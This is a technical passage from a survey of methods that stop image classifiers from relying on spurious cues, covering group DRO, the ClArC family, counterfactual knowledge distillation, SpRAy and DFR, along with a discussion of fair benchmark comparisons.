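Fixed group weights would be simpler, but they can't always select the network with the lowest worst-group loss. Suppose there are two groups and three possible networks. The first network has losses of 0 and 1 on the groups, the second has 1 and 0, and the third has 0.6 on both. The third has the lowest worst-group loss. With fixed weights $w$ and $1-w$, its weighted loss is always 0.6, while at least one of the other two has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so no choice of $w$ selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind. They also prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex,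 as it is for a last layer on frozen features. However, finding those weights requires solving the worst-group problem anyway.

#### Why it needs strong regularization

Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group. When a network fits every training image perfectly, the loss is near zero in every group, so there is almost nothing left to minimize. On CelebA with standard settings, group DRO and ERM both ended with a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on new images.

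Regularization, meaning anything that stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly, makes the choice of objective matter again. The network must then make some errors, and group DRO keeps them from concentrating in one group. Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms on Waterbirds: penalizing large weights 10,000 times as strongly as usual, and stopping training after one pass through the data. The table shows group DRO's WGA.

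| Regularization | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong weight penalty | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 74.2% | 86.0% |

Higher training accuracy on the worst group went with lower accuracy on new images from that group. Regularization alone is not enough, since the same strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under empirical risk minimization. The right form of regularization also depends on the network. For the language model trained on MultiNLI, early stopping helped but stronger weight penalties didn't.

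#### Adjusting for group size

Small groups still tend to do worse on new images than in training. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on new images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term that grows as the group shrinks:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\left(L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a setting to tune. With $C=2$, the added term is $2/\sqrt{56}=0.27$ for waterbirds on land and $2/\sqrt{3498}=0.03$ for landbirds on land. The waterbirds therefore count as the worse group until their training loss is 0.23 below that of the landbirds. Adding such a constant in ERM would make no difference, because the same network would still minimize the average loss.

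The adjustment raised WGA on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. It raised WGA by only 1.1 points on CelebA, where the weight penalty had already made the groups more alike in this respect. If $C$ is too large, the small groups do better but the large ones do worse.

#### What it needs, and using it afterwards

Group DRO protects only against cues that define the groups, but the group labels needn't be perfect. In one CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. WGA on the four original groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method was trained with the original groups. Lipstick is a good proxy for gender in these portraits, so the result is weak evidence about cues for which nobody has a related label.

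Sagawa and colleagues designed group DRO to replace ERM in the original training run. Delzer and Bender describe this as training from scratch, although the networks in the 2019 experiments started from pretrained weights. Applying the method to a finished classifier, as Delzer and Bender do, worsens the problem of zero loss. A base model that has memorized its training images starts with almost no loss in any group, so the running group weights stay nearly equal and the gradients are tiny. The first change probably comes from the weight penalty, which shrinks the network's weights until it no longer fits some examples.

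### Removing a direction from the activations

Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced in 2022, edits activations as they pass through the network. It assumes that the cue corresponds to a single direction $v$, called a *concept activation vector*, in the activations of some layer.

To estimate it, one takes images of a single class, some with the cue ($q=1$) and some without it ($q=0$). The estimate that Delzer and Bender prefer is the covariance between the activations $a$ and the cue label, divided by the variance of the label. For a cue that is either present or absent, this is just the difference between two means:

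$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)}=\bar a_{q=1}-\bar a_{q=0}.$$

Dividing the result by its length gives $v$. As with the sparse autoencoder, using a single class keeps the correlation between cue and label out of the estimate.

An older way to estimate $v$ is to train a linear classifier to detect the cue and use its weights. These weights can point in the wrong direction because the classifier also uses activations that help it cancel noise. Suppose the cue raises only the second of two activations, and both share the same noise. The best detector subtracts the first from the second, so its weights point along $(-1,1)$, while the cue acts along $(0,1)$. The difference between the mean activations with and without the cue recovers $(0,1)$.

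In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) compared both estimates with the change in activations caused by adding an object to an image. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On computer-generated birds, the covariance estimate scored 0.82 and the classifier's weights scored 0.10. For light reflections on skin images, the scores were 0.62 and 0.34.

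These estimates came from pairs of images that differed only in the added object. Using ordinary images with and without the object lowered the covariance estimate to 0.56 and 0.47. If a change has a similarity of 0.56 with $v$, removing $v$ leaves 83% of that change's length, although some of what remains may not affect the answer.

#### The projection

P-ClArC inserts a layer that replaces each activation vector $a$ with

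$$h(a)=(I-vv^{\mathsf T})\,a+vv^{\mathsf T}z,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the mean activation of the images without the cue. The first term removes the part of $a$ that lies along $v$, and the second puts in the typical value for an image without the cue. For $a=(3,4)$, $v=(0,1)$ and $z=(1,1)$,

$$h(a)=(3,0)+(0,1)=(3,1).$$

The first activation is unchanged, and the second is now always 1, so later layers can't use the second one to tell images apart.

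The rest of the network may work without fine-tuning, particularly if the cue occurs in only one class and the classifier already handles images without it. Otherwise, one can fine-tune the layers after the projection. The earlier layers have to stay frozen because they could learn to encode the cue in a new direction. A related method, A-ClArC, uses the mean of the images *with* the cue as $z$, so that every image seems to have it. A-ClArC usually requires fine-tuning, since the classifier associates the cue with one class.

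The user has to choose the layer, and the best choice can be hard to guess. Delzer and Bender found that the best layer differed even between two versions of one dataset that had the same cue.

#### What is lost when the directions overlap

The projection is harmless if everything except the cue lies at right angles to $v$. Suppose instead that core evidence of strength $c$ produces the activations $c\,u$ with $u=(0.6,0.8)$, and that the last layer's score is $u\cdot a$. Before the correction, the score is $c$. Afterwards it is

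$$u\cdot h(c\,u)=\bigl(1-(u\cdot v)^2\bigr)c+(u\cdot v)(v\cdot z)=0.36\,c+0.8 .$$

In this case, the vector $(3,4)$ from the example above is core evidence of strength 5, and the image may not contain the cue at all. The image's score falls from 5 to 2.6. An image with a score of −5 rises to −1.0, so the gap between the two shrinks by 64%. A less clear image with a score of −1 rises to +0.44 and changes class. Fine-tuning could restore the scores here, because the first activation still contains core evidence. If $u$ and $v$ were parallel, no core evidence would be left for fine-tuning to use.

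Bareeva and colleagues found overlaps of this kind in real networks. On skin images, the direction for reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. Correcting a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, for three such artifacts lowered its accuracy on images without the artifacts from 83.3% to 61.0%.

A cue can also be irrelevant for one class and essential for another. A classifier may recognize horses by the striped hurdles they jump over, but removing stripes from the activations would make it harder to tell zebras from horses.

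#### Correcting only when necessary

The reactive variant, R-ClArC, applies the projection only to images that meet a condition. The condition can be that the network predicts a class associated with the cue, that a separate detector finds the cue in the image, or both. In the hurdles example, R-ClArC would apply the projection when the network predicts "horse" but not when it predicts "zebra".

Bareeva and colleagues tested this on two kinds of computer-generated birds. They added a green box to a third of the class 0 training images and relabeled those images as class 1, so the network learned to classify any image with a box as class 1. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on new images, where the correct label for any image with a box is class 0.

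| When the projection applies | Images without the box | Images with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 98.8% | 12.1% |
| Always (P-ClArC) | 40.1% | 100% |
| If the network predicts class 1 | 40.1% | 100% |
| If a detector finds the box | 97.6% | 97.0% |

The results for P-ClArC are consistent with a network that predicts class 0 for every image. The direction for the box overlapped with the direction for class 1, so removing the box direction pushed ordinary class 1 birds into class 0. Applying the correction only when a box is detected helps, because images of these birds don't contain one. Applying it only when the original network predicts class 1 doesn't help, because these birds meet that condition.

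This was the most favourable of the three architectures in the test. On the other two, no reactive variant raised accuracy on images with the box, and it stayed at 27.3% or less. The reactive variants protected accuracy on images without the box but didn't correct the classifier. A relevance map showed one of these networks relying half as much on the box as before, even though its accuracy on images with the box was unchanged.

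Reactive correction limits the loss to images that trigger it. It can still damage useful features in those images, and if the detector misses the cue, the wrong answer stays uncorrected.

### Penalizing sensitivity to the direction

Right-reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC), from a 2024 study by Dreyer and colleagues, uses the same direction $v$ but trains the network to ignore it. It adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

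$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\left(\nabla_a\bigl[m\cdot f(a)\bigr]\cdot v\right)^2 .$$

Here $f(a)$ is the list of class scores that the later layers compute from the activations $a$, and $m$ contains one weight per class. The expression in parentheses measures how fast the weighted scores change when the activations move along $v$. Fine-tuning on the loss $L$ reduces this rate and is also meant to keep the predictions correct.

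With a single score $w\cdot a$, the gradient is $w$. If $w=(2,3)$ and $v=(0,1)$, the penalty is $\lambda\times 3^2$, and training shrinks the second weight toward zero. P-ClArC has the same immediate effect because its projection makes the second activation constant, so the second weight no longer matters.

Unlike P-ClArC, RR-ClArC adjusts the other weights at the same time. In the example with overlapping directions, suppose it removes the second weight completely. The activations $(3,4)$ and $(-3,-4)$ still differ in the first entry, and a weight of 1.67 there restores the original scores of 5 and −5. P-ClArC gets this benefit only if someone fine-tunes the network after the projection.

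Setting an entry of $m$ to zero leaves that class out of the penalty. For example, one could penalize the "horse" score for responding to stripes without penalizing the "zebra" score. Alternatively, the entries can switch at random between 1 and −1 during training. Dreyer and colleagues found that this works better as a regularizer.

Like P-ClArC, the method depends on the accuracy of $v$. It also competes with the classification loss, which still rewards using the cue in the biased training data. If $\lambda$ is too small, the network keeps using the cue, and if it is too large, the network may stop using useful features that overlap with $v$. Delzer and Bender had to search values from 0.1 to 10 million, and small changes in the settings could alter the result drastically.

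A gradient also measures only the effect of small changes. Unless the later layers are linear, a network could be insensitive to slight changes in a watermark and still respond when the whole watermark appears.

### Adding images that break the correlation

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) changes the training data instead. A *counterfactual* is an altered version of an image that makes the classifier change its answer, with as little alteration as possible. What had to change shows what the classifier relied on. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe the method, which calls the biased classifier the student:

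1. For each training image, generate a counterfactual that the student assigns to another class.
2. Show the original and the counterfactual to a teacher, who decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the counterfactual to the training data with the original label.
4. Retrain or fine-tune the student on the enlarged dataset, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose the student is a hair-colour classifier that relies on gender. The generator may then change its prediction for a blond woman from "blond" to "not blond" by giving her a man's face and leaving her hair as it is. The teacher labels the new image "blond" because of the hair, and the image is added to the training data, which lacked blond men.

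Delzer and Bender replaced the human expert with a teacher model trained on balanced data, which is itself an extra resource. The teacher doesn't require anyone to identify the cue in advance or label it.

#### Why an empty minority group is not an obstacle

DFR and group DRO can't give weight to a group that has no examples. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC can still work with an empty group as long as one class contains images both with and without the cue. If the cue matches the label in every image, it never varies within a class, so neither method can estimate $v$.

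CFKD can still generate the missing images. Suppose the cue matches the label in all 1,000 training images, and 800 of the counterfactuals change only the cue. With those 800 added, the cue matches the label in 1,000 of 1,800 images. Its accuracy as a predictor falls from 100% to 56%, so training should now favor the core feature. Delzer and Bender cite a 2023 study in which CFKD reduced reliance on the cue even when the minority groups were empty.

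The last step can be very similar to DFR. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each image and then fine-tuned only the student's last layer. The main difference from DFR is that the minority examples are generated. Each altered image keeps the other details of its original, so the new minority images can be as varied as the majority images they were made from.

#### What the generator has to do

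A faint pattern of noise is often enough to flip a network's answer, but it gives the teacher no information. To avoid such changes, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, the generator used in both studies, relies on a diffusion model, a network trained to produce realistic images. It also uses a smoother copy of the student to guide its changes, which makes misleading noise patterns less likely. It limits each counterfactual to one feature and makes later counterfactuals of the same image change something else, so the method can deal with several cues at once.

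Correcting a classifier with generated images assumes that the generator can change the cue without changing the core feature, which may not hold. This is especially difficult when the minority group is empty, because a diffusion model trained on the same data had no examples of the combination it must generate. The assumption is also hard to check in specialized fields. Delzer and Bender could not tell whether altered images of tissue were realistic or correctly classified, so they could not work out why the correction failed on one of their tissue datasets.

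It is less clear what to do with counterfactuals whose true class did change. Bender and colleagues write that their method adds these too, with the new label, but their pseudocode adds only those whose class stayed the same. Delzer and Bender discard counterfactuals whose class changed, arguing that they usually fall into majority groups. This is true when a blond woman becomes a dark-haired woman. But a waterbird on water that becomes a landbird on water joins a minority group in Waterbirds, so discarding that image loses a useful example. Their argument holds for Waterbirds only if counterfactuals that change the class usually change the background too.

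Bender and colleagues decide when to stop by measuring *feedback accuracy*, the share of counterfactuals on validation images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If the teacher agrees for 60 of 200 images before the correction and 150 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 30% to 75%. Measuring it requires no group labels, but it can only detect reliance on features that the generator can change.

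The workload grows with the number of classes, because each image can change to any other class. With ten classes, there are nine possible changes per image, compared with one for two classes.

### Getting group labels from heatmaps

The other methods need someone to label the cue. *Spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to reduce that work by sorting images according to how the classifier reached its answer. It has four steps:

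1. Compute a heatmap for each image that shows how much each part contributed to the answer.
2. Measure how similar each heatmap is to the others, and connect each one to its nearest neighbours.
3. Use this network of connections to describe each heatmap with a few numbers, so that closely connected heatmaps get similar numbers, and group them into clusters.
4. Inspect the clusters, decide which of them reflect use of the cue, and label all their images accordingly.

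The heatmaps come from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts with the classifier's score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j .$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ in the previous layer contributes to it. If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. SpRAy can also cluster the relevances in a deeper layer, which helps when two cues cover the same part of the image.

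SpRAy's labels are good only if heatmaps are similar for images that share a value of the cue and different for images that don't. Delzer and Bender checked this on five tasks. In Squares, an artificial dataset, the class is the brightness of a small square and the cue is the brightness of the background. The other tasks were to classify whether a face is smiling, with the opacity of a watermark as the cue; hair colour, with gender as the cue; cancer in tissue, with a hospital's colour cast as the cue; and an ovarian follicle's stage of growth, with its size as the cue. Every dataset except the follicle one had 1,000 images for training and validation, with only ten in each minority group.

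For the worst and best group in each dataset, the table shows what share of the images SpRAy assigned to that group had the right label for the cue.

| Dataset | Minority groups | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Two | 81.8% | 100% |
| Squares | One | 98.4% | 100% |
| Smiling | Two | 20.0% | 99.4% |
| Smiling | One | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Hair colour | Two | No usable labels | No usable labels |
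| Hair colour | One | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Tissue (one class only) | Two | 72.7% | 99.6% |
| Tissue | One | 64.5% | 99.8% |
| Follicles | Two | 63.4% | 96.5% |

The labels for Squares are nearly perfect, since the 81.8% comes from only two errors among 11 images. The 20% is for people who are not smiling and have an opaque watermark. SpRAy put 30 images in this group, including six of the ten that belonged there and 24 that did not.

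Errors on this scale would largely undo the balancing in DFR. If someone drew the same number of images from each of the four groups that SpRAy found, about 90% of the non-smiling faces would have a faint watermark, compared with 30% of the smiling ones, so the watermark would still predict the label.

On the hair colour task, SpRAy often grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender. In one of the tissue datasets, it grouped images that had a black bar across them, and these were all in one class. These clusters were useless as labels for the intended cue, but they may have revealed other spurious correlations in the small samples. Delzer and Bender had no labels to test this with.

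The table also makes SpRAy look more automatic than it was. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable labels, possibly because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender instead plotted each heatmap as a point in two dimensions and outlined the clusters by hand, after trying many layers and settings. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same clusters.

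## What is a fair comparison when one method needs extra unbiased data?

DFR works best on held-out data, because the base model may have memorized the examples it trained on. This caused a problem when Delzer and Bender compared DFR with group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD. They wanted all five methods to start from the same base model and data, but the base model had already trained on nearly all the minority images.

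They considered three ways to supply the data DFR needs. They could set some data aside before training the base model, but that model would then see fewer minority images, and every method would have to start from it. They could give DFR additional images, but they judged this an unfair advantage. They chose the third option, letting DFR reuse images from the base model's training set, so that every method received only the base model and its original training and validation data. They warn that this choice probably made DFR less effective.

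### The three arrangements on 1,000 images

Four of Delzer and Bender's datasets had a version with 1,000 images, split into two majority groups of 490 and two minority groups of 10. They used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, so each minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The table shows the images that the base model and DFR would get under each arrangement, including two versions of setting data aside. Group sizes are in the order majority, minority, minority, majority.

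| Arrangement | Base model trains on | Cue matches class | DFR refits on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside 4 images per group | 388 / 4 / 4 / 388 | 99% | 16 new images |
| Set aside 8 images per group | 384 / 0 / 0 / 384 | 100% | 32 new images |
| Give DFR 100 extra images per group | 392 / 8 / 8 / 392 | 98% | 400 new images |
| Reuse training images | 392 / 8 / 8 / 392 | 98% | 32 familiar images |

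DFR could also take the two validation images from each minority group, but then there would be none left for choosing when to stop.

Setting data aside hurts training here because minority images are so scarce. If all eight are removed, nothing in the training data shows that the cue is unreliable. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this effect on the benchmarks by training base models without the minority groups. The base model's worst-group accuracy (WGA) fell from 74.9% to 31.9% on Waterbirds and from 55.6% to 8.4% on CivilComments.

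A weaker base model doesn't always lead to a weaker corrected model, though. On CivilComments, with the same total amount of data, DFR raised the 8.4% model to 66.5% using the withheld comments, but raised the 55.6% model to only 58.0% using comments it had already been trained on. This may not carry over to the 2026 study, because Kirichenko and colleagues started from pretrained networks, while Delzer and Bender started from random weights. A network that starts from random weights and is never trained on an exception may not learn the core feature at all.

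Delzer and Bender also argue that the other methods would not benefit from held-out data. This seems too strong. Group DRO has little loss left to minimize when the base model has memorized every minority image, so eight held-out images per group would help it too. P-ClArC could use such images to estimate the direction of the cue.

Reuse has the opposite problem. Delzer and Bender report that the base model had usually classified all 32 images correctly before DFR began, so the loss was tiny and the last layer hardly changed. The only exception they name is the follicle dataset, where DFR had 372 images and the base model got 81.6% of them right. But their training accuracies show another on the smiling task with two minority groups, where the base model got only one of the eight training images in its worst group right. Memorization therefore can't explain a weak correction on that task.

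Some of DFR's disadvantage also comes from how they ran it: they continued training the existing last layer, without a penalty on its weights. The original version trains a new last layer from scratch, so its loss doesn't start near zero, and it worked well on Waterbirds even with reused images. The 2026 results therefore reflect both the lack of held-out data and a version of DFR that is especially sensitive to that lack.

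### What the other methods could do with 400 more images

Suppose DFR gets the 100 extra images per group. The pool grows by 40%, from 1,000 images to 1,400, but each minority group grows from 10 images to 110. Finding the 400 extra images may also require looking through many more. If each minority group makes up 1% of a hospital's images, someone has to look through about 10,000 images to find 100 from each.

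ERM would also benefit from the same 400 images. Adding them to the training data would bring the groups to 492, 108, 108 and 492 images, so the cue would match the class in 984 of 1,200 images, or 82%, instead of 98%.

In the earlier two-cue example, this would be enough to correct the classifier. The core cue there agrees with the label 90% of the time and has a weight of 2.20. The weight of the spurious cue falls from

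$$\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02}\approx 3.89\qquad\text{to}\qquad \ln\frac{0.82}{0.18}\approx 1.52 ,$$

so the core cue now wins whenever the two disagree. ERM would be right 90% of the time in every group, just like DFR on balanced data. With $m$ extra images per group, the core cue wins once

$$\frac{784+2m}{800+4m}<0.90 ,$$

which happens when $m$ exceeds 40. A real network could still memorize the exceptions and rely on the cue, so ERM might gain much less than this. But a comparison in which only DFR gets the images can't show how much of the gain is due to DFR.

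Group DRO would have something to minimize again. Suppose the base model has a loss of 0.001 on the eight minority images that it memorized and an average loss of 2.0 on the 100 new ones. The average for the group rises from 0.001 to

$$\frac{8\times 0.001+100\times 2.0}{108}\approx 1.85 ,$$

and group DRO would give that group a large weight.

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC would get a better estimate of the cue's direction. They compare the mean activations of images with and without the cue, and the noise in that difference is proportional to $\sqrt{1/n_1+1/n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images. Going from 392 and 8 images to 492 and 108 cuts the noise by a factor of about 3.4. CFKD's diffusion model, which generates the altered images, would learn from 108 real examples of each rare combination instead of 8.

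### What counts as a resource?

Methods can differ in the labels they receive as well as the number of images, so the table lists the examples and labels used by seven methods. DFR has two rows because the 2022 and 2026 studies used different data for it. The rows for AFR and SELF describe how their developers ran them, and the last four rows describe the 2026 study.

| Method | Examples used for the correction | Labels for the cue or group, to fit | Group labels, to select | Other aids |
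|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR, 2022 | Balanced part of the validation set | Yes | Yes | – |
| DFR, 2026 | 32 reused training images (372 for follicles) | Yes | Yes | – |
| AFR | 20% of the training data, unseen by the base model | No | Yes | – |
| SELF | Up to 500 examples from half of the validation set | No | Yes | Earlier copy of the base model |
| Group DRO | All training data, reused | Yes, for all | Yes | – |
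| P-ClArC | Training data, reused | Yes, within one class | Yes | – |
| RR-ClArC | Training data, reused | Yes, within one class | Yes | – |
| CFKD | Training data and generated images | No | No | Teacher and diffusion model |

All seven methods also use class labels. SELF needs them only for the examples it selects, while CFKD gets the labels for its generated images from the teacher.

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC used more labels in this study than the methods require. Labels for the cue in one class are enough to estimate the direction. But Delzer and Bender chose the settings and the stopping point by average group accuracy (AGA) on the validation set, which requires group labels for both classes. Dreyer and colleagues had instead trained for a fixed ten epochs.

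Pretraining is easy to overlook because every method in a study usually gets the same amount, but it can still affect the ranking because a method that changes only the last layer depends on the features already in the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues ran DFR on Waterbirds with a base model trained from random weights, WGA was 53.9%, compared with 92.9% with pretraining. This 39-point drop is about twice the 18 points that DFR added to the pretrained base model. On CelebA, which has far more training images, DFR still reached 85.0% without pretraining.

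The amount of tuning differed widely between methods in the 2026 study. DFR had fixed settings except for the stopping point. For group DRO, Delzer and Bender tried five strengths of the weight penalty. For P-ClArC, they searched 52 combinations of 13 network positions, two classes and two ways of estimating the direction, not counting choices such as whether to average the activations over the image. RR-ClArC had several more settings. CFKD ran mostly on default settings because a full search would have taken too long. A longer search is more likely to find good settings, but with two validation images per minority group it is also more likely to pick a poor model by chance.

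Counting runs doesn't measure computing time, however. Fine-tuning took one or two minutes for P-ClArC. Group DRO often needed several hundred epochs and sometimes over a thousand, but never took more than two hours. An epoch of RR-ClArC took between 10% and 100% longer than one of ERM. CFKD needed the most computation, and Delzer and Bender limited it to one round of image generation, partly to keep the comparison fair.

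### Is CFKD's teacher extra data?

Delzer and Bender refused to give DFR extra balanced images, but they trained CFKD's teacher on a balanced version of each dataset. Although the base model never saw those images, it learned from the teacher's judgements, which contained information that the cue is irrelevant. The rule that every method receives only the base model and its original data therefore did not hold for CFKD.

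They reply that the teacher stands in for a human expert. They assume that someone using the method would know the field well enough to classify images accurately, including those from minority groups. This defence is reasonable, because a doctor who can recognize a tumour doesn't need a balanced dataset to do so, and using a network as the teacher makes the experiment easier to repeat.

But an expert's time is also a resource, and CFKD uses a lot of it even though it needs no group labels. With four altered images for each of the 1,000 training and validation images, an expert acting as the teacher makes 4,000 judgements, while labelling the cue in every original image would take 1,000. CFKD's advantage is that the expert doesn't have to know what the cue is, so the two kinds of work are not interchangeable.

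The substitution also leaves out the difficulties a human would have. A network trained on the task gives an answer for every image, however unrealistic. A pathologist might judge the altered tissue images better than Delzer and Bender could, but the experiment doesn't measure how often experts would disagree or be unable to answer.

One could test how much the teacher and the generator contribute by giving other methods access to them. For example, DFR could refit its last layer on a group-balanced mix of original and generated images, with the teacher's labels. If it then did as well as CFKD, the advantage would come from the new images and not from how CFKD uses them. A simpler baseline is the teacher itself, which already classifies the same images without having learned the cue. That baseline isn't available when the teacher is a human expert, because the classifier is meant to do the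 expert's work.

### The dispute over validation data

The 2022 benchmark comparisons raise a similar question, because DFR fitted its last layer to the validation set while most competing methods used that set only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly all the competing methods also need group-labelled validation data. They argue that anyone who has such data should use it to improve the model, not just to tune it.

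They also describe the competing methods' validation sets as rich in minority examples. That is true of Waterbirds but not of CelebA, where blond men are as rare in the validation set as in the training set. Tuning requires a sufficient number of minority examples, and CelebA's validation set has 182. Even some methods without group labels depend on minority examples. Kirichenko and colleagues mention one by Lee and colleagues (2022) that trains several classifiers and chooses between them using examples on which they disagree, so the validation set must contain enough minority examples to produce disagreements.

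Their reply is sound as practical advice, but fitting can extract much more information from a dataset than tuning can. Choosing one of seven penalty strengths conveys at most $\log_2 7\approx 2.8$ bits of information about the validation set, while fitting DFR's last layer sets 2,048 weights. Still, a few bits can matter a lot if the settings give very different results, as the forms of regularization did for group DRO.

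A fair comparison uses methods that had the same labels for the same purposes. Kirichenko and colleagues also ran DFR without fitting it to the validation set, which gives it the same information as group DRO. The usual DFR has the same information as Spread Spurious Attribute, Nam and colleagues' method. The table shows WGA for each method. Kirichenko and colleagues took the figures for group DRO and Spread Spurious Attribute from other papers.

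| Method | Group labels to fit | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| DFR, reused data | Training | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| DFR, minority groups withheld from base model | Training | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| DFR, validation data | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

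With group labels on the training data, DFR on reused examples did worse than group DRO on all four datasets, by 1 to 12 points. When the minority groups were withheld from the base model, DFR matched group DRO on CelebA but was still 1.5 to 4.7 points worse on the other three. With group labels on the validation set, DFR and Spread Spurious Attribute were about equal. DFR did better on Waterbirds and worse on CelebA and MultiNLI, and the difference of 0.2 points on CivilComments is well within the variation between runs. The claim that DFR matches the best methods therefore depends on fitting DFR to the validation set.

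It is hard to say whether DFR or group DRO had the advantage in supervision on CelebA. Group DRO used group labels for all 182,637 training and validation images, while DFR used them for only the 19,867 validation images. But DFR had the benefit of labelled images that its base model had never seen.

#### What happens when rivals train on the validation set too?

When LaBonte and colleagues added half of the validation set to ERM's training data, without group labels, ERM still scored about 11 points lower than DFR on Waterbirds and more than 40 points lower on CelebA, though DFR used the same half. ERM gained little from these images because the original training images far outnumbered them. On Waterbirds, adding 600 evenly mixed images only lowers the share of images whose background matches the bird from 95% to 90%. On CelebA, the added images have nearly the same mix of groups as the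 training set, so the correlation hardly changes.

At the other extreme, Kirichenko and colleagues took a network with ImageNet weights and trained all its layers on only the group-balanced validation images. The table compares the result with their base model and with DFR.

| | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on the training set | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Whole network on balanced validation images | 89.3% | 84.4% |
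| DFR on balanced validation images | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Training an ordinary network on the balanced images closes most of the gap between ERM and DFR, even though Waterbirds has only 532 of these images and CelebA has 728. DFR is still about 4 points better on each dataset, probably because its features come from a network that also learned from the much larger training set.

Retraining more of the network didn't make better use of the balanced images. When Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last block of layers from scratch, worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA. Retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6% and 77.8%.

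These tests cover only ERM. The closest comparison for group DRO uses Nguyen and colleagues' CROIS, which applies group DRO to the last layer. With half of the validation set, CROIS was 1.5 points behind LaBonte and colleagues' DFR on Waterbirds and 1.5 points ahead on CelebA. The two methods perform similarly when they fit the last layer to similar data.

### Which protocol answers which question?

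Which protocol is fair depends on what data the people correcting the classifier have or can collect. Some can't collect any more data, while others already have a balanced set and want to know how best to use it.

| Protocol | What each method receives | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | The base model and its original data | What can someone do who can't collect anything more? |
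| Equal total budget | The same images, divided between training and correction as the method requires | What is the best way to build a classifier from these images? |
| Equal extra data | The same base model and the same new images | What is the best way to use new unbiased images on an existing classifier? |
| Accuracy curves | The same resources, in increasing amounts | How much data does a method need before it is worth using? |
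| Separate rankings | Whatever its category of supervision allows | Which method is best for someone who has these labels? |

Delzer and Bender's protocol is closest to the first, apart from CFKD's teacher. It is realistic for a hospital with a finished classifier and no new patients of the rare kind. A poor result for DFR under these conditions is weak evidence of how DFR would do if the hospital collected 100 images per group.

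#### Equal budgets

Giving each method the same total budget removes the dilemma over held-out data, because each method can split the data in the way that suits it. DFR can withhold four or eight minority images per group from its own base model, while group DRO can train on all of them. However, the methods then no longer correct the same base model, so differences between the base models also affect the results. Delzer and Bender used identical base models to exclude such differences. Training several base models for each method and averaging the results would reduce the problem but take more computing time.

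This protocol also counts the data a method holds back as data it uses. LaBonte and colleagues did this by comparing their "free lunch" method with ERM trained on the whole training set. If ERM had trained on only 95% of it, as their base model did, the comparison would have hidden part of the method's drop in performance on MultiNLI.

Giving every method the same extra data is a suitable comparison when the classifier is already in use, but it requires deciding how the other methods use that data. ERM could retrain from scratch on all 1,200 images, continue training from the base model, or use only the 400 extra images. These options could give very different results, so it is best to tune the choice like any other setting. All methods should also be free to use some of the extra images for validation. Moving 25 per group from fitting to validation would leave DFR with 75 per group for fitting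 and increase each minority group in the validation set from 2 images to 27.

Reporting every method both with and without the extra images helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the extra images raise WGA from 50% to 80% for ERM and from 50% to 85% for DFR. Comparing DFR with the images to ERM without them suggests that DFR adds 35 points, but ERM gains 30 of those points from the images alone.

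#### Curves over the number of labels

A comparison at one budget can be misleading if the ranking changes with the budget, as it did when DFR overtook AFR on CelebA with more labels. Nam and colleagues compared Spread Spurious Attribute with Just Train Twice (JTT) at four budgets, where both methods had the same share of the validation set's group labels. JTT used these labels only for tuning, while Spread Spurious Attribute also trained on some of them. The table shows WGA, with JTT's results copied from its original paper.

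| Share of validation set | 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | 86.7% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 76.0% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute, Waterbirds | 89.0% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 87.1% |
| JTT, CelebA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute, CelebA | 89.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 86.7% |

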